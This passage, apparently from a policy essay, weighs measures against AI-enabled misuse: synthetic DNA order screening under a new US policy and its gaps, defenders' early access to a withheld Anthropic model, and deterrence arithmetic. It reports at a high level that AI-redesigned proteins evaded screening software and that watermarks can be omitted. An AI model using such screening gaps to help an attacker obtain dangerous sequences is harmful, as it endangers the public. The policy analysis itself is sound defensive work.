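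The bigger weakness of export controls against criminals is that they apply only to foreigners, so they wouldn't affect an American who attacks an accounting firm in his own city. A host would also need to know its customers' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in June. Export controls on hosts would therefore have to start with the identity checks that American cloud companies never had to adopt.

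### Screening DNA orders

A scientist can order DNA from a company that makes it from a sequence typed into a website. The company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins, and verify that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to want it. If the sequence matches something dangerous, a specialist can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 strategy from a Washington think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint against biological attacks. Nearly every way of engineering a microbe that could cause a pandemic depends on it, and a small number of companies make the more complex sequences. Screening DNA orders works the same way whether an attacker got instructions from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It also creates an obstacle that Hong and colleagues left out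 of their laboratory trial.

American guidance has asked suppliers to screen since 2010, but it was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A later attempt to make screening a condition of federal research funding stalled in 2025, when a new president's order told agencies to revise it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

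- Anyone with federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is possible under set conditions.
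- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening programs. Under the previous rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover people who use their own money, as an attacker probably would. Suppliers may choose to screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier.

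British screening guidance from October 2024 is voluntary, and no binding rule appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which does not appear to have become law. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

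*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises further gaps that scientists described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about sequences too short for the policy to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter microbes without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

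Gronvall's second point matters because Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the anthrax letters both grew existing bacteria, so screening would have stopped neither of them. Screening is more useful against someone who wants to build a virus he can't otherwise get, a task where a capable model might also help him most.

The evidence on how well screening works is mixed. In a test reported in 2024, Esvelt's group obtained disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. A year later, a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, which Google DeepMind has since developed to put a watermark in proteins designed by AI. But a supplier can find the watermark only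 if the designer's software added one, and someone running an open biology model could leave it out.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets four goals for 2030, two of them with figures: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier has a 72% chance of being caught.

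Screening DNA orders can reduce harm even from attackers who cannot be deterred. In the earlier example, 100 such attackers each had a 1% chance of success. If all of them needed synthetic DNA and a caught order ended the attempt, screening would cut the expected number of successful attacks from 1 to 0.28, and the chance of at least one from 63% to 24%.

However, the benefit disappears if attackers know which suppliers don't check. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen orders, without making DNA costly or hard to get for legitimate customers. The American policy may make that harder because, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. A supplier missing from the list may still screen its orders, but an attacker would know to try unlisted suppliers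 first.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public, and first gave access to the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

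This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws. Nobody knows how many attacks it prevented, because that depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws.

The length of defenders' head start depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking. If the lag starts when a closed model becomes public, and defenders get exclusive access two months earlier, they have 6 to 9 months before a similar open model appears. They lose part of this time if the closed model's safeguards fail or another developer releases a similar model sooner than expected.

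In that time, somebody also has to write a repair for each flaw defenders find, and users have to install it. Many users still hadn't installed Microsoft's repair when WannaCry struck, almost two months after Microsoft released it. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox showed. Automatic updates shorten the delay, but a hospital may not be able to restart a scanner or an old control system whenever an update arrives.

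Once users install the fix for a software flaw, it stops everyone who relied on that flaw, including spies and attackers whom no penalty would deter. But early access for defenders would have done little against the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. To prevent those attacks, organisations needed to install existing updates and follow ordinary security advice.

A head start is much less useful against disease. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but it still took longer than any of the recent estimates of the lag. Defenders also can't start developing a vaccine for a virus they don't know about. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in natural outbreaks.

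### How these measures make punishment more likely

Records from hosts and cloud companies can help police identify a misuser. In the earlier example, a man who broke into an accounting firm had a 3.2% chance of punishment, and better records raised it to 6.4%. The chance had to reach 10% to deter him. With the other steps unchanged, investigators would have to identify the offender in about 63% of reported cases, up from 20%. Customer checks alone are unlikely to raise the rate that far.

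Better defences can help deter an attacker when the threat of punishment is not enough. If repaired software halves his chance of a successful break-in, his expected gain falls from $50,000 to $25,000. A 6.4% chance of a penalty equivalent to $500,000 gives him an expected loss of $32,000, so the crime is no longer worthwhile. This assumes that police pursue failed break-ins as hard as successful ones. They may not, because many victims never report an attack that did no damage.

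Screening DNA orders can alert police while an attacker is still gathering materials. A report to the FBI can give investigators a name and a delivery address. They can then arrest someone whom the threat of punishment would never have deterred, and prosecutors can charge him with an attempt.

The records also help investigators after an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a deterrent in itself, since an attacker who expects to be traced has more to fear. The Justice Department took nearly seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax case, so the requirement to keep DNA orders on file for eight years is not excessive.
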